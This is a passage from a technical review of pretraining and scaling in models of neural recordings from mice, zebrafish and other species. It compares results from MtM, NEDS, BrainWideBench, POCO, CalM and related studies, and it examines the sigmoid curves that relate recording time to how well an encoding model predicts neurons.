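### MtM with 1, 10 and 34 sessions

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues pretrained their MtM model on 1, 10 and 34 repeated-site sessions and fine-tuned each version on five held-out sessions. They did the same with NDT2, which groups neurons into patches, and with a model that had the same design as MtM but was trained only on hidden time steps.

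The three methods scaled differently on the same recordings. MtM kept improving up to 34 sessions on every measure except decoding the mouse's choice, which stopped improving at 10. With time-step masking alone, most scores levelled off at 10 sessions, including predictions of hidden neurons from visible ones and the decoding of whisker movement. NDT2 improved between 1 and 10 sessions but gained little or nothing from the next 24. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because NDT2's patches produce very long sequences of tokens, which become harder to handle as the data grow.

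Changing the masking removed the plateau at 10 sessions, so the plateau is not a fixed property of these recordings. However, three dataset sizes are too few to determine the shape of a curve, and the experiment did not test more than 34 sessions.

### NEDS and 74 sessions

The next year, many of the same researchers introduced NEDS, a transformer that receives both neural activity and behaviour as tokens (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*). Training hides all the neural activity, all the behaviour, or random parts of either or both, so one network learns to decode behaviour and to predict neural activity from behaviour and task variables. Zhang and colleagues call the second task encoding, although the input is a description of the trial and the mouse's movements rather than the image on the screen.

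They pretrained NEDS on 74 repeated-site sessions from 73 mice, then fine-tuned it on ten other mice. For comparison, they trained a smaller NEDS on each of the ten mice alone. They also pretrained POYO+, NDT2 and a linear decoder on the same 74 sessions:

| Model | Encoding | Choice | Block | Wheel speed | Whisker motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDS, one session | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
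| NEDS, 74 sessions | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| POYO+, 74 sessions | – | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| NDT2, 74 sessions | – | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Linear decoder, 74 sessions | – | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

(Encoding is in bits per spike. Choice and block are accuracies. Wheel speed and whisker motion are R² values for the variation that remains after subtracting the average trial.)

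Pretraining improved NEDS on all five tasks. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 4 to 11% for decoding and 24% for encoding. (The averages in the table imply about 35% for encoding, so the 24% was probably calculated in another way, perhaps session by session.)

Zhang and colleagues describe this as evidence that performance scales with data and model size, but they tested only two amounts of data, one session and 74. These are about six doublings apart, and all of the improvement could have come from the first ten sessions. The single-session transformer is also smaller, with about 3 million parameters compared with 12 million in the pretrained one. Size alone does not explain the gain, because a 12-million-parameter NEDS trained on a single session overfitted and scored only 0.09 on encoding. They don't report results for a 3-million-parameter network trained on all 74 sessions, which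 would show how much of the gain depended on the larger network.

The encoding gain also depends on the choice of baseline. NEDS adds learned vectors to each token to mark its position in time and whether it represents neurons or behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues removed these vectors from the single-session model, its encoding score rose from 0.20 to 0.25 without data from any other animal. The model pretrained on 74 sessions scored only 0.02 higher than this version, compared with 0.07 higher than the original single-session model. However, removing the vectors worsened the decoding of wheel speed and whisker motion, and the paper reports no 74-session model without them.

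Model design mattered at least as much as pretraining for decoding movement. NEDS trained on one session predicted wheel speed better than POYO+ or NDT2 pretrained on 74 sessions, and it matched POYO+ on whisker motion. NDT2 performed about as well as the linear decoder, slightly better on the two movements and slightly worse on choice and block. A larger NDT2 with 44 million parameters did not help, since its pretraining progressed similarly and reached similar validation results.

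These comparisons may be unfair to the other models. Zhang and colleagues rewrote NDT2 to fit their own procedure, and its training became unstable with 74 sessions until they halved the learning rate. They also trained POYO+ only on two-second windows aligned to trials, without the random time shifts its designers normally use to vary the data.

The restriction to trials makes the dataset much smaller than the number of sessions suggests. The 74 sessions contain about 14 hours of usable data, or about 11 minutes each. With 50 time steps a second and five tokens per step (one for neurons and four for behaviour), that comes to

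14 × 3,600 × 50 × 5 = 12.6 million tokens

which agrees with the paper's figure of roughly 13 million. Zhang and colleagues also give a total of about 400,000 neuron-hours, but they multiply all 27,380 neurons by all 14 hours. Each neuron appeared in only one session, so the actual total is about 5,000.

### Brain regions in the learned weights

Each neuron in NEDS has a row of weights at the input and another at the output. Zhang and colleagues joined the two rows and trained a simple classifier to predict which of the five target regions a neuron belonged to. The classifier was correct for 83% of neurons in the ten held-out mice, although NEDS was trained without region labels. It was more accurate with weights from the pretrained model than with weights from single-session models, and more accurate when NEDS was trained on both neural activity and behaviour than on either alone.

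This is evidence that a neuron's relation to behaviour and to its neighbours carries information about where the neuron is. It doesn't show that NEDS represents regions the same way in every mouse, because the researchers pooled the neurons from all ten mice and randomly split them into training and test groups. The classifier had therefore already trained on other neurons from the same recordings. A harder test would train the classifier on some mice and apply it to others.

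### Sessions from mismatched regions

*Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers* (2025) examines whether every added session helps, which neither MtM nor NEDS shows. Jiang, Chen and colleagues gradually increased the number of pretraining sessions and measured how well the models predicted neural activity. They examined two kinds of heterogeneity. The first is visible in the records before training, such as a difference in the regions the probes reached. The second remains among sessions whose records look alike.

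Adding sessions helped less when the brain regions were mismatched, both for predicting individual neurons and for predicting whole regions. This would be expected if much of what a model learns is specific to a region. A network can learn about the general statistics of spikes from a session in the cerebellum, but little about which hippocampal neurons fire together.

*Inferring Spatiotemporal Structure through Self-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, 2026), a longer version of the work, tested both the repeated-site recordings and the Brainwide Map. Jiang concludes that pretraining improves the prediction of neural activity, but that the improvement grows only modestly with more data. The MtM and NEDS results also show that pretraining helps, so the dispute is over whether the number of sessions is the right thing to count.

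### How five sessions beat 84

Some tasks did improve steadily as sessions were added, and for these Jiang and colleagues asked whether a few good sessions could account for the improvement. They ranked the sessions as follows:

1. Pretrain a separate model on each candidate session.
2. Fine-tune each of these models on the held-out session of interest.
3. Score the models on validation data from the held-out session, and rank the candidates by the results.
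4. Pretrain a new model on the highest-ranked sessions together.

Models pretrained on as few as five chosen sessions did better than models pretrained on all 84. Jiang also compared this selection with the reverse order, starting from the lowest-ranked sessions.

Jiang ranked the candidate sessions using data from the target animal, which is legitimate as long as the final scores come from separate trials. Each of the five held-out sessions had its own ranking, so the five most useful sessions for one recording can't be assumed to replace the other 79 for every mouse. A laboratory could use the method only after recording from its new animal. It would also have to run the search, which for 84 candidates and five targets requires 84 short pretraining runs and 420 rounds of fine-tuning.

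The full set of 84 sessions includes the chosen five, so it contains at least as much information, and a network that weighted each session correctly would do at least as well with all of them. If training draws on every session equally, the best five make up only 6% of the training data, and a small network may lose some of what it learned from them while fitting the rest. The result is therefore evidence that the network failed to use the other sessions well, and different weights, a larger network or longer fine-tuning might help. The smaller NDT3 showed similar interference.

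Ranking the sessions also changes the shape of the curve. If researchers add the most useful sessions first, the curve will flatten even if every session helps, because the ranking makes each later session less useful than the one before. Adding the least useful sessions first creates the opposite bias. Only an average over many random orders estimates what a laboratory would gain by recording another typical session.

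A further limit is that all the models were neural data transformers, tested only on how well they predicted neural activity. The MtM experiments suggest that such results can depend on the training method. On repeated-site data, performance with one kind of masking levelled off at 10 sessions, while performance with another kept improving up to 34. Decoding might also scale differently, because better predictions of neural activity did not reliably improve decoding in the NDT3 experiments.

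OmniMouse is the clearest contrast, because it improved each time the training set grew, with no selection of sessions. But its recordings all came from visual cortex, so it avoided most of the mismatch between regions that Jiang and colleagues studied. OmniMouse also did not compare useful sessions with less useful ones, so the published curves could not show whether a small, well-chosen subset might have matched all 323 sessions for a particular mouse.

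Jiang and colleagues later softened their conclusion. In the first version, they wrote that earlier claims of benefits from scaling "may be premature". In *Not All Sessions Are Equal*, a version for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, they wrote that such benefits may need re-examination given the differences between sessions. The later wording is closer to what the experiment supports. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that session counts measure the amount of useful data, but it doesn't establish a limit on what larger datasets can achieve.

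### BrainWideBench

A scaling plot usually compares a model with versions of itself trained on less data. It can show that pretraining helped that model, but not whether a simpler model trained only on the new animal's data would have done as well. Readers also can't compare plots from different groups, because each group chooses its own sessions, tasks and scores. Andre and colleagues built BrainWideBench to test models in the same way on the Brainwide Map.

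They used 126 mice for pretraining (423 sessions, 561.5 hours of recordings) and reserved 13 other mice for testing (29 sessions, 40.7 hours). For ten of the test mice, every session had to pass checks on both the neural and the behavioural recordings. The researchers added three mice with recordings from the cerebellum, which is rare in the dataset, and dropped those animals' faulty sessions. The test data are thus cleaner than average, and scores on ordinary recordings might be lower.

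Quality varies widely among neurons too. Only 67,160 of the dataset's 610,701 units (11%) pass all the filters for clean signals and sufficient firing. Andre and colleagues use every unit for decoding, because a decoder can learn to ignore bad ones. They test predictions of neural activity only on the good units, because a contaminated unit would be a faulty target. Each test session has about 130 good units on average.

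The benchmark's main comparisons use a single pretraining set and therefore do not produce a scaling curve. It is also not fully independent of the models it ranks, because its authors include designers of POYO+, MtM and several other entries. However, Andre and colleagues have released all the data and code, so others can check the rankings. (Openness has a cost, since a future entrant could train on the test sessions. The researchers are relying on trust to prevent this.)

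### Decoding in new mice

The decoding tests cover eight variables, each in a one-second window. Models adapt to a new mouse using the first 40% of its trials. The next 20% determine when training stops, and the last 40% are used for testing. Keeping the trials in chronological order prevents a model from scoring well by recognising slow changes in the recording.

Andre and colleagues tested four pretrained models and seven types of model trained on each session alone. These results cover five of the eight variables:

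| Model | Licking | Whisker motion | Wheel speed | Right paw speed | Choice | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on one session* | | | | | | |
| Linear | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 7.73 |
| NDT | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 6.80 |
| POYO | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 4.80 |
| Convolutional network | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 3.74 |
| *Pretrained* | | | | | | |
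| MtM | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 4.05 |
| Stitched NDT | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 3.58 |
| POYO+ | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 2.53 |

(Choice is an accuracy averaged over left and right, so guessing scores 0.5. Licking is the share of deviance explained, a version of R² for counts. The others are R². The average rank covers all eight variables, and lower is better.)

POYO+ had the best average rank and beat single-session POYO on all eight variables. The stitched NDT beat the single-session NDT on seven. Both comparisons support pretraining, but neither isolates its effect because the models also differ in what they are trained to do. POYO+ trains on several behaviours at once, while single-session POYO learns one at a time. The stitched NDT first learns to reconstruct neural activity, while the single-session version learns only to decode.

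The most informative comparison is with a convolutional network, an older, simpler model that slides small filters along the recording. Trained on a single session, it outperformed both the pretrained MtM and the stitched NDT on six of the eight variables, though sometimes by very little. It also slightly outperformed POYO+ on whisker motion. Plots comparing MtM only with versions of itself trained on less data would not have shown these results.

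This result is weak evidence against pretraining, for two reasons. MtM and the stitched NDT were pretrained to predict neural activity and were trained on the behavioural tasks only during fine-tuning. The researchers also tuned the single-session models extensively for individual sessions and tasks, but adapted the pretrained models with a largely standard procedure. Pretraining may therefore save a laboratory a lot of work even where it doesn't improve the score.

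Transfer was also far from complete. POYO+ explained only 36% of the variance in wheel speed and 25% in paw speed, and it identified the mouse's choice 69% of the time. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a probe may sit in a region that carries little information about the movement being decoded.

With only 13 test mice, small differences in rank are unreliable. Andre and colleagues found that choosing different test animals did not change the ranking of broad groups of models, but could change the order within a group.

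### Predicting neurons in new mice

In the second set of tests, models predict neural activity instead of behaviour. One task is population prediction, known in the benchmark as co-smoothing, and the other is forecasting activity in the last 200 milliseconds of a window. LFADS, one of the single-session models, is a recurrent network that summarises a population's activity in a few shared signals.

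| Model | Population prediction | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, one session | 0.200 | 0.065 |
| LFADS, one session | 0.421 | 0.325 |
| NDT, one session | 0.304 | 0.343 |
| Stitched NDT, pretrained | 0.369 | 0.384 |
| MtM, pretrained | 0.459 | 0.288 |

(All scores are in bits per spike.)

A different pretrained model came first on each task. Andre and colleagues write that pretrained models outperformed the single-session ones on all the measures, but this is true only of the better of the two pretrained models on each task. LFADS beat the stitched NDT at population prediction, and both LFADS and the single-session NDT beat MtM at forecasting.

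In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that MtM beat time-step masking on every measure of neural prediction. On the benchmark, however, the stitched NDT, which uses time-step masking, forecast much better than MtM and had a better average rank in decoding. Andre and colleagues attribute MtM's strength at population prediction to its training, in which most steps hide neurons or regions and fewer hide time steps. The earlier result did not carry over to a wider set of regions, but it may have been right for its own data, since the two studies used different recordings and test windows.

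Andre and colleagues first split each session chronologically, as they had for decoding, but the stitched NDT's scores dropped sharply between the validation trials and the later test trials. They suspect that the probe shifts in the tissue, causing the spike-sorting software to assign spikes to the wrong units. A vector that describes unit 40 at the start of a session may therefore describe it poorly an hour later. To address this, they alternated five-minute blocks of training, validation and test data, so the published scores apply to predictions made within minutes of some calibration data.

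### Identifying regions in new mice

The third set of tests uses a harder version of the region test that Zhang and colleagues ran on NEDS. A classifier learns from the pretraining mice which of ten broad regions each neuron belongs to, then labels neurons in the 13 new mice without any region labels from those mice. For each region, the F1 score combines the share of the region's neurons that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that region that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across regions. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among ten regions scores at most about 0.1.

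The best classifier scored 0.13 using the vectors that POYO+ fitted to each neuron. The stitched NDT reached 0.19 and MtM 0.16. Simple statistics of the gaps between a neuron's spikes, without a pretrained network, reached 0.52 when the classifier could also use neighbouring neurons on the same probe. NuCLR, which computes each vector directly from recorded activity, scored 0.65.

NEDS was not tested here, so its 83% accuracy can't be compared directly with these results. But the low scores of POYO+ and MtM show that even when brain regions can be found in a model's weights, its description of neurons may not hold across animals. These models fit their neuron vectors separately to each new recording, and only as far as decoding or prediction requires. Two hippocampal neurons in different mice can therefore get quite different vectors, even though the gaps between their spikes are similar.

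## Smaller imaging studies in mice and zebrafish

In the largest datasets, pooling recordings usually helps modestly, an animal's own recordings help more, and performance sometimes stops improving as networks get larger. Smaller imaging studies help test whether these patterns hold with other methods, tasks and species. They also vary factors that the larger experiments kept fixed, such as which types of neuron are included in pretraining and whether the model represents single neurons.

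### Pretraining on neurons with regular activity

The Allen Brain Observatory is a public collection of calcium recordings from mouse visual cortex. Its mice come from 13 genetic lines, and in each line only certain types of neuron carry the calcium sensor. In *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining*, Bae, Richards and colleagues (2025) tested whether the types of neuron in the pretraining data matter. They pretrained POYO-CAP, a modified POYO+, on 134 sessions from four lines (about 2,700 cells), then fine-tuned it on 299 sessions from the other nine (about 37,600 cells). The paper doesn't give the number of mice.

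They chose the four lines using two statistics of each neuron's calcium trace:

skewness = average of ((x − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴

Here x is the signal at one moment, μ is its average and σ is its standard deviation. Both measures are high for a neuron that is mostly silent but occasionally bursts, and low for one whose activity fluctuates evenly around its average.

Bae and colleagues ranked the 13 lines on each statistic and kept the lines before the largest jump. Median skewness rises from 1.99 to 3.51 over the first four lines, then jumps to 5.11 in the fifth. Median kurtosis jumps from 22.6 in the fourth line to 55.9 in the fifth. The same four lines are therefore selected on both statistics. Three contain inhibitory neurons, which suppress other cells, and the fourth contains excitatory neurons from a deep layer of cortex. Because the method selects whole lines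 rather than individual neurons, regularity can't be separated from every other difference between these cell types.

During pretraining, the network predicts its own internal representation of the second half of a time window from the first half. It also learns, with a much smaller weight, to classify the direction of moving stripes (gratings) on the mouse's screen. After fine-tuning, the researchers tested it on gratings and on reconstructing frames of a film:

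| Pretraining data | Film | Gratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.492 |
| Regular neurons (POYO-CAP) | 0.593 | 0.555 |
| Random selection of the same size | 0.532 | 0.254 |
| Irregular neurons plus some regular ones | 0.543 | 0.313 |
| Regular neurons, without the grating labels | 0.496 | 0.099 |

(Film scores are structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Grating scores are accuracies, and guessing among eight directions would give 0.125.)

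POYO-CAP's scores are 12 to 13% higher than those of the network without pretraining. Pretraining on randomly selected neurons didn't really help on the film and did much worse on gratings, so the choice of neurons seems to matter, though the comparison is not exact because that version also decoded from a different set of neurons. Pretraining on the same regular neurons without labels made both scores worse than no pretraining, so the labels mattered too. Part of the gain from labels may come from training on the same task in other mice, since gratings are also one of the two tests.

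No mouse appears in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but Bae and colleagues retrained the whole network on the fine-tuning mice and tested it on other trials from those same mice. The film was a single 900-frame clip, so the test doesn't show whether the decoder could reconstruct an unfamiliar film.

They also write that their approach makes data 1.98 times as efficient, but they calculated this number rather than measuring it by training on less data. The calculation uses the inverse of a signal's variance as its information content, so any signal that varies less counts as more informative.

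### What this implies about model size

Bae and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and fitted a line to their film scores. The slope was 0.018 for POYO-CAP, which was pretrained on regular neurons, about 0.013 without pretraining, and 0.006 with the mixture. The mixture worked well in small networks, but larger ones gained little from it. The paper describes the baselines as reaching a plateau or becoming unstable, yet the network without pretraining improved at more than two thirds of POYO-CAP's rate. The reported significance test shows only that POYO-CAP's slope is above zero, not that it is steeper than the others.

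Even so, claims that model size has stopped mattering call for caution, because a plateau may depend on what the network trained on as well as on how much. OmniMouse's plateau above 80 million parameters could partly reflect its mix of neurons, and a different training order might have let the largest network outperform the smaller ones. POYO-CAP can't settle this because it decodes images, whereas OmniMouse mostly predicts neural activity. A model that has to predict irregular neurons can postpone training on them but can't leave them out. In the International Brain Laboratory recordings, training on five chosen sessions worked better than training on 84, which fits the idea that selection can matter more than quantity.

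### Widefield images and a shared map

In widefield calcium imaging, a camera films much of the upper surface of the cortex, and each pixel records the combined glow of many cells. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (Hosseini, Erturk and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer called WiCAT on 378 of these recordings from 38 mice. Thirteen of the mice (26 sessions) licked a spout to report the location of a sound or light. The other 25 (352 sessions) pulled a lever after a tone.

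Pooling is easier here because cortical regions lie in nearly the same place in every mouse. Software can shift, rotate and scale each recording to fit a standard atlas, so a given pixel shows roughly the same tissue in every animal. WiCAT divides each frame into 16 patches and learns a vector of 512 numbers for each patch position. All mice share these 8,192 numbers, so the total doesn't grow as mice are added, unlike OmniMouse's identity parameters.

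Aligning recordings to an atlas doesn't work for matching single cells across mice. An atlas can place a neuron in the right region, but neighbouring neurons often respond to different things, so two cells at the same position in different mice may have different roles.

Widefield images avoid this problem by losing the differences between neighbouring cells. In the earlier two-neuron example, one cell fires 10 times a second and the other 5, and they swap when the arm moves the other way. If both lie under one pixel, the pixel reflects 15 spikes a second for either direction, so it can't show which way the arm moved. Widefield recordings can show how activity varies across regions, but they can't test whether a model predicts the activity of single neurons. Hosseini and colleagues also reduced every frame to 128 by 128 pixels, which is a sixteenth of the original pixel count for the licking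 task.

### Decoding in mice the model has never seen

For each task, Hosseini and colleagues pretrained the network on one group of mice, fitted a linear decoder of movement on a second group, and tested both on a third group without adjusting either. The pretraining groups had 7 and 13 mice, and the other groups had 3 and 6.

| R² | Licking task, decoder mice | Licking task, new mice | Lever task, decoder mice | Lever task, new mice |
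|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| WiCAT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Pretraining helped most on the new mice. The score of 0.33 should be interpreted with caution, since a decoder fitted to shuffled behaviour scored 0.11 on the same mice, probably because every trial of the licking task has similar timing. On the lever task, the score with shuffled behaviour was about zero.

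The network can decode activity from a new mouse without any labels from that animal, which MOJO could not do in monkeys. The shared map makes this possible because a patch's position already indicates what its signal is likely to mean. When the researchers deliberately misaligned the recordings, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the score on new mice in the licking task fell from 0.33 to 0.13.

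They also varied the amount of pretraining data from 5% to 100%, or 4.3 doublings. Scores rose on both tasks, and on the lever task they were still rising at 100%. The results appear only as curves, so the exact gain per doubling is not available. The amounts of data are also small. The full pretraining set has 14 sessions for the licking task and 184 for the lever task, so 5% is less than one licking session or about nine lever sessions. Enlarging the network from 6.6 to 36 million parameters also improved decoding, but even the largest network was well below the size at which OmniMouse levelled off.

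Pretraining on the other task was less useful. With the network frozen, it gave 0.46 on the licking task and 0.29 on the lever task, about the same as the results from the decoder mice without pretraining.

### Recording length and other fish

Larval zebrafish are transparent, and they are the only vertebrates in which researchers can record the whole brain at cellular resolution, according to the forecasting benchmark *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025). *POCO* (Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 34 fish from two laboratories, with about 11,000 neurons per fish in one dataset and 77,000 in the other. It also used 12 sessions from four mice, with about 1,600 neurons each, and 45 sessions from worms.

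POCO forecasts the next 16 time steps from the previous 48. A small network makes a forecast for each neuron from its own past, and a POYO-style encoder adjusts it according to the activity of the whole population. Calcium signals change slowly, so Duan and colleagues compare the model with a forecast that simply repeats the last value:

score = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of repeating the last value)

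Training one model on all sessions of a dataset, instead of one model per session, raised the score from 0.466 to 0.525 in the first fish dataset. The gain was much smaller in the second (0.433 to 0.440) and in mice (0.415 to 0.420). These tests used held-out stretches of the training recordings, so the animals were the same ones used in training. In a separate test on new sessions, pretraining raised the score from 0.497 to 0.532 in the first fish dataset but made no difference in the second.

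The fish scores are also for forecasts of 512 combined signals per fish, not single neurons. When Duan and colleagues forecast single neurons in the first dataset, POCO scored 0.251 and the small network without the population encoder scored 0.254, so activity from the rest of the brain apparently did not improve the forecast.

POCO improved steadily as Duan and colleagues trained on larger portions of each recording, while a simple linear model did not. POCO also improved as they added sessions from the same dataset. But the recordings last about an hour at most, so the experiment doesn't test training on many hours from one animal. Increasing the encoder from one layer to eight barely changed the scores.

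Pretraining on fish data from a different laboratory lowered scores. Pretraining on the second fish dataset and fine-tuning on the first gave 0.464, compared with 0.497 for training from scratch. The reverse gave 0.349, compared with 0.424. The two laboratories used different calcium sensors and imaging speeds, and gave their fish different experiences. Fine-tuning may have adjusted only the neuron and session vectors, because other scores in the same comparison match those from tests that did so. If so, retraining the whole network might have recovered some of the loss.

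Duan and colleagues suspect that pooling helps only when the animals are similar enough. They simulated groups of 16 brains with 300 neurons each and varied how much of the wiring the brains shared. Pooling helped more when the wiring was nearly identical than when it was unrelated. For the nearly identical brains, their formula implies a correlation of at least 0.997 between the connection strengths of any two.

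*Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) compares adding training data from other zebrafish with adding more from the same fish. Its model forecasts neural activity from microscope video. Pretraining on two or eight other fish raised the error slightly, from 0.0257 to 0.0259. Adding about 14% more data from the test fish lowered the error to 0.0253. The other fish had no map of individual cells, so the model was pretrained to predict the brightness of points in the image instead of the activity of each cell. This mismatch may have contributed to pretraining's failure to help.

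In *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025) identify each neuron by its position in the brain instead of a learned vector. Like WiCAT, their model can run on a new animal without fitting. On one new fish, they report an average error below 0.02 in the predicted probability of a spike. This number is hard to judge because they don't compare it with the error from a baseline that repeats the last value. They also didn't vary the amount of data.

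### Mice in a maze, and transfer between species

*CalM* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from eight mice that chose between the arms of a maze. The dataset has 286 sessions and 273,770 neurons in six brain regions. Six mice (189 sessions, 197,704 neurons) were used for pretraining, and the other two (97 sessions, 76,066 neurons) were left out of pretraining to serve as new animals.

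CalM converts every four time steps of a neuron's trace into one of 128 learned codes. A transformer then predicts the next code from the neuron's past and from the other neurons. For the new mice, Xu and colleagues froze the transformer and fitted vectors for the neurons and sessions, and each neuron's weight in the movement decoder.

| | Pretraining mice | New mice |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, POCO | 0.367 | 0.332 |
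| Forecasting, CalM | 0.380 | 0.338 |
| Decoding, POYO+ | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Decoding, CalM | 0.75 | 0.68 |

(Forecasting scores are correlations. Decoding scores are R², averaged over three components of the mouse's movement.)

CalM kept its lead in decoding on the new mice, but its lead in forecasting was not statistically significant. All four scores were lower on the new mice, but there were only two new mice, so the drop may reflect those particular animals. Xu and colleagues did not vary the number of sessions or the size of the network. They also did not compare pretrained and untrained networks on the same new sessions, so CalM's results show that a pretrained network can transfer but not how much the pooling contributed.

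Three of the same researchers then tested transfer between species in *CAPT* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). They pretrained a network on the maze recordings, froze it, and adapted it to eight other datasets: three from mice, three from zebrafish and two from worms. For forecasting, they fitted only new neuron and session vectors. CAPT did better than POCO, POYO+ and CalM.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Duan and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from mixing species. A frozen mouse network can be useful in fish without being better than the same network trained on fish. CAPT also differs in design from its competitors, so we can't tell how much of its lead over them came from the mouse recordings.

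### Agreement and limits to comparison

The studies agree most on the value of training on similar recordings. WiCAT gained less from recordings of a different task, POCO got worse with data from another laboratory's fish, and the video model gained more from data on the same fish than on eight others. CAPT is the main sign that a network can transfer to very different recordings. Increasing model size helped in POYO-CAP and WiCAT but barely helped in POCO.

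The sizes of the gains are not comparable, because the studies measure different things:

| Model | What it predicts | Score | Test animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| POYO-CAP | Images, from neurons | Structural similarity, accuracy | Absent from pretraining, present in fine-tuning |
| WiCAT | Movement, from cortical regions | R² | New, with no adjustment |
| POCO | Neural activity, from its past | Improvement over repeating the last value | Mostly the training animals |
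| CalM | Neural activity and movement | Correlation, R² | Two new mice, after fitting their vectors |

Forecasting scores can differ because of how the researchers prepared the signal. Xu and colleagues smoothed the recordings used for CalM, making each value 15% new measurement and 85% the previous smoothed value. In a test on single sessions, CalM's correlation was 0.46 with this smoothing and 0.30 without it. When Duan and colleagues filtered out fast fluctuations, POCO's score in mice rose from 0.42 to 0.55, whereas pooling all the mouse sessions had raised it by only 0.005.

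## Curves fitted across studies and simulations of their shape

Mineault and colleagues tried to put ten encoding studies of visual cortex on a single scale, to estimate how long a laboratory would have to record before a model could predict a neuron's activity well. They then proposed a formula for encoding models that distinguishes between what a model learns from one animal and what it learns from pooled data.

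### Ten studies on one scale

Mineault and colleagues took each study's average score on held-out data, either from its text and tables or by reading values off its graphs. They converted the scores to FEVE and plotted them against total stimulus time in the recording. Repeats count towards this time, so 300 one-second images shown 12 times each make an hour. For each brain area they fitted the curve

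FEVE = σ(a log t + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the recording time, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and c shifts it left or right. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the explained share divided by the unexplained share:

FEVE / (1 − FEVE) = e^c · t^a

A FEVE of 50% means odds of 1, and a FEVE of 80% means odds of 4.

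The fitted curves reach 80% after about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for macaque V4. V1 is the first area of cortex to process visual input, and V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to more complex shapes. Only the macaque V1 recording would fit in a single Neuropixels session, which lasts three to four hours. For V4, a laboratory would need permanently implanted electrodes or a method that can return to the same cells for several days.

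These are best-case figures. The test images resembled the training images, so the 80% applies to images like those used in training. Nine of the ten studies used still images, and Mineault and colleagues expect films to need more data because a neuron's response to a film has more features to fit. The studies also used different images and processed their recordings differently.

The conversion to FEVE is also rough. Where a study reported a correlation, Mineault and colleagues squared it, which works if the original researchers had already corrected for noise. Otherwise the result can be far too low. In the earlier example of a cell with 10% repeatable variance, a correlation of 0.3 squares to 0.09, but the FEVE is 0.9.

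Another problem is that only five of the studies varied the amount of training data. Each of the others tested one network on one amount. If the groups with longer recordings also had better networks, gains from those networks would appear in the fitted curve as gains from the extra hours. This effect could be large, because Wang and colleagues' network outperformed its predecessor by 25 to 46% on the same data.

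### Where the sigmoid comes from

Mineault and colleagues were surprised that a sigmoid fitted so well, and looked for a simple case that would produce one. They found it in linear regression. Suppose a neuron's response is a weighted sum of M known features plus noise:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_M w_M + noise

The response is scaled so that the weighted sum has a variance of 1, and the noise has variance v. The model estimates the weights from N observations.

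1. Before any data, each weight has a variance of 1/M. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is therefore M.
2. Each observation adds about 1/v to the precision, so after N observations it is M + N/v.
3. The remaining uncertainty about each weight is 1 / (M + N/v), which equals v / (N + Mv).
4. Adding this up over all M weights gives the share of the response that the model still gets wrong, Mv / (N + Mv).
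5. FEVE is the rest:

FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mv) = σ(ln N − ln M − ln v)

(The paper's own derivation has a stray factor of M in three intermediate lines, but its final formula is correct.)

The odds are therefore N / (Mv). They double when the data double, and halve when the number of weights or the noise doubles. For a cell with 10% repeatable variance (v = 9), a model with 100 weights reaches 50% after 900 observations and 80% after 3,600, which is an hour at one picture a second.

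The approximation needs many more observations than weights. Without noise, the formula gives a perfect score after one observation, but even ten observations can't determine 100 weights. Mineault and colleagues argue that the conditions for digital twins usually favour the approximation, with noisy data, thousands of observations and often fewer than 100 readout weights per neuron.

Real neurons fire spikes, so they also simulated a more realistic neuron. They generated random features and random weights, passed the weighted sum of the features through an exponential to get a firing rate, and drew a spike count from a Poisson distribution with that rate. At their settings, about 17% of the variance in the counts is repeatable. They estimated the weights from different amounts of data and scored the predictions on new data. The scores again followed a sigmoid in log time, and models with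 more weights needed more data to reach the same score.

### A ceiling set by the core

In the regression example, the model already has the right features and only has to learn their weights. A core-readout model gets its features from the shared core, and these may be the wrong ones.

Mineault and colleagues give the example of a V1 neuron that responds to an edge of a certain polarity (light to dark, say) but tolerates small shifts in its position. A weighted sum of pixel brightnesses can't reproduce this tolerance, however much data researchers use to fit the weights, so the model needs a core that computes non-linear features of the image before the weighted sum.

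The simulation of a flawed core divided the features that drive each neuron into two sets and let the model use only one. The other set acted as extra noise. The whole curve shrank, so it levelled off below 1 even with unlimited data. It also moved to the right, because the part of the response that the model could learn was weaker relative to the noise. The simulation may overstate this shift, because the formula for mixing the two sets also reduces the neuron's total drive. With an even mix, the variance of the drive is half what it is with a perfect core.

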